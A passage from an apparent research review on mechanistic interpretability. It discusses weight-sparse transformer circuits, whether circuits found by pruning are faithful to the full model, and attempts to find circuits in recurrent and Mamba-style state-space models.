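Gao and colleagues tested another circuit more strongly by using it to predict a mistake. This circuit closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the earlier tokens. They expected a long list to dilute the average, so that the model would treat the list as less deeply nested. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and its accuracy fell along with the signal. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also cause it to close an unnested list with two brackets.

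Individual sparse weights may also be meaningful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests a description of when a weight matters by removing the weight. If the description is correct, performance should fall on inputs where the weight is described as active and stay the same on others. The paper reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights pass this test, far more than in dense models.

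The main drawback is that sparse models need much more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Today's chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little work. The researchers also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, lists both problems as unsolved.

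As with the bonsai networks, a conventionally trained model may not work the same way as a readable sparse one. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with extra layers that translated activity between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became more likely to predict the other kind. This was an early result on two simple tasks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways to address the inefficiency of training sparse models, which are extracting circuits from dense models and making training more efficient.

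### Do the small circuits match the full model?

Even in a sparse model, pruning can produce a convincing circuit that the model doesn't use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and some did on the third.

Drori then invented a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Leo ran", the circuit had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. A well-trained model would not do this, but pruning put together a new computation from existing parts, a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

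A second test is more worrying because it involves a task the model could actually do. Each sentence named two people, and the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first. In all the examples used for pruning, one person was male and the other female. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person, but this rule always fails when both people have the same gender. The full model wasn't relying on that rule, since it gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in same-gender cases. But many of the 77 pruning runs that met the standard found a circuit that failed almost completely in those cases.

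Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average activity, which Drori suspects may give more faithful circuits. One reader suggested removing random or deliberately awkward subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the circuit couldn't depend on one convenient combination of removals. Hadad and colleagues similarly require a circuit to work whatever values the removed parts take.

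Sparse training also doesn't guarantee one circuit per task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that OpenAI's sparse models still used different circuits when the same task appeared in different forms.

### Attempts on recurrent and state-space models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct recurrent version of OpenAI's experiment. It may not work as well, because a sparse recurrent network can still spread out its computation. In *Sparse RNNs can support high-capacity classification*, Turcu and Abbott (2022) trained a very sparse network to sort inputs into two classes by amplifying its response to some and not others. No single place in the network ever held all the relevant information. Similarly, the memory of the rank-one network with 10% of its weights still depends on about 1,000 connections.

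*Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026), the closest work on recurrent networks, argues that penalizing individual weights ignores how signals travel over several steps. It describes recurrent networks trained with a penalty on these longer pathways instead, which reduced communication between units with little loss of performance. This penalty may suit recurrent networks better, because two weak connections can still form an important loop.

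Researchers can also make most of the network linear, as in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*. The network's behaviour then divides into linear regimes that they can analyse separately to identify operations such as gating, even if the weights are dense.

State-space models such as Mamba also carry a recurrent state forward, and results from one of them closely resemble the distributed case. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied the gates that control how strongly each new token overwrites the state. In Mamba-2, a group of channels called a head shares one gate. They identified 254 heads, about 5% of the total in one model, whose gates responded specifically to the start of a text. Silencing these heads badly damaged the model's predictions for the first few tokens and reduced its success at finding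 a fact planted in a longer text from 30 out of 30 to zero.

Jiang and Zhang then chose a second set, the heads with the strongest activation. Silencing these did at least as much damage at the start of a text, although the two sets had only 13 heads in common, about as many as two random sets of that size would share. Neither set could make up for the loss of the other, so they weren't simply backups. Similarly, removing any randomly chosen sixth of the rank-one network's weights destroys its memory.

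The Mamba-2 models had dense training, so this doesn't show that sparse training would fail on them. But circuits in transformers may be a poor guide to what sparse training would reveal in Mamba-2. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) found that circuits in Mamba and a transformer had similar activity but low functional similarity.

Recurrent computation can also be spread over time, with the same weights doing different jobs at different steps. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* describes a method that silences units for short periods and measures how strongly they influence one another at each moment. An earlier version, *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, applied the method to a memory task in which a context signal changed the rules. It found separate circuits for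 holding the memory, switching it and responding to the context. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed stable while the gating circuit reorganised. A single pruned graph would combine all these moments and hide that change.

Langdon and Engel's decision task would be a good place to try weight-sparse training on a recurrent network, because we already know what to look for. If the eight-node mechanism appeared as a few actual units, with context units directly inhibiting the units for the irrelevant feature, sparse training would have turned a distributed mechanism into one that pruning could find.
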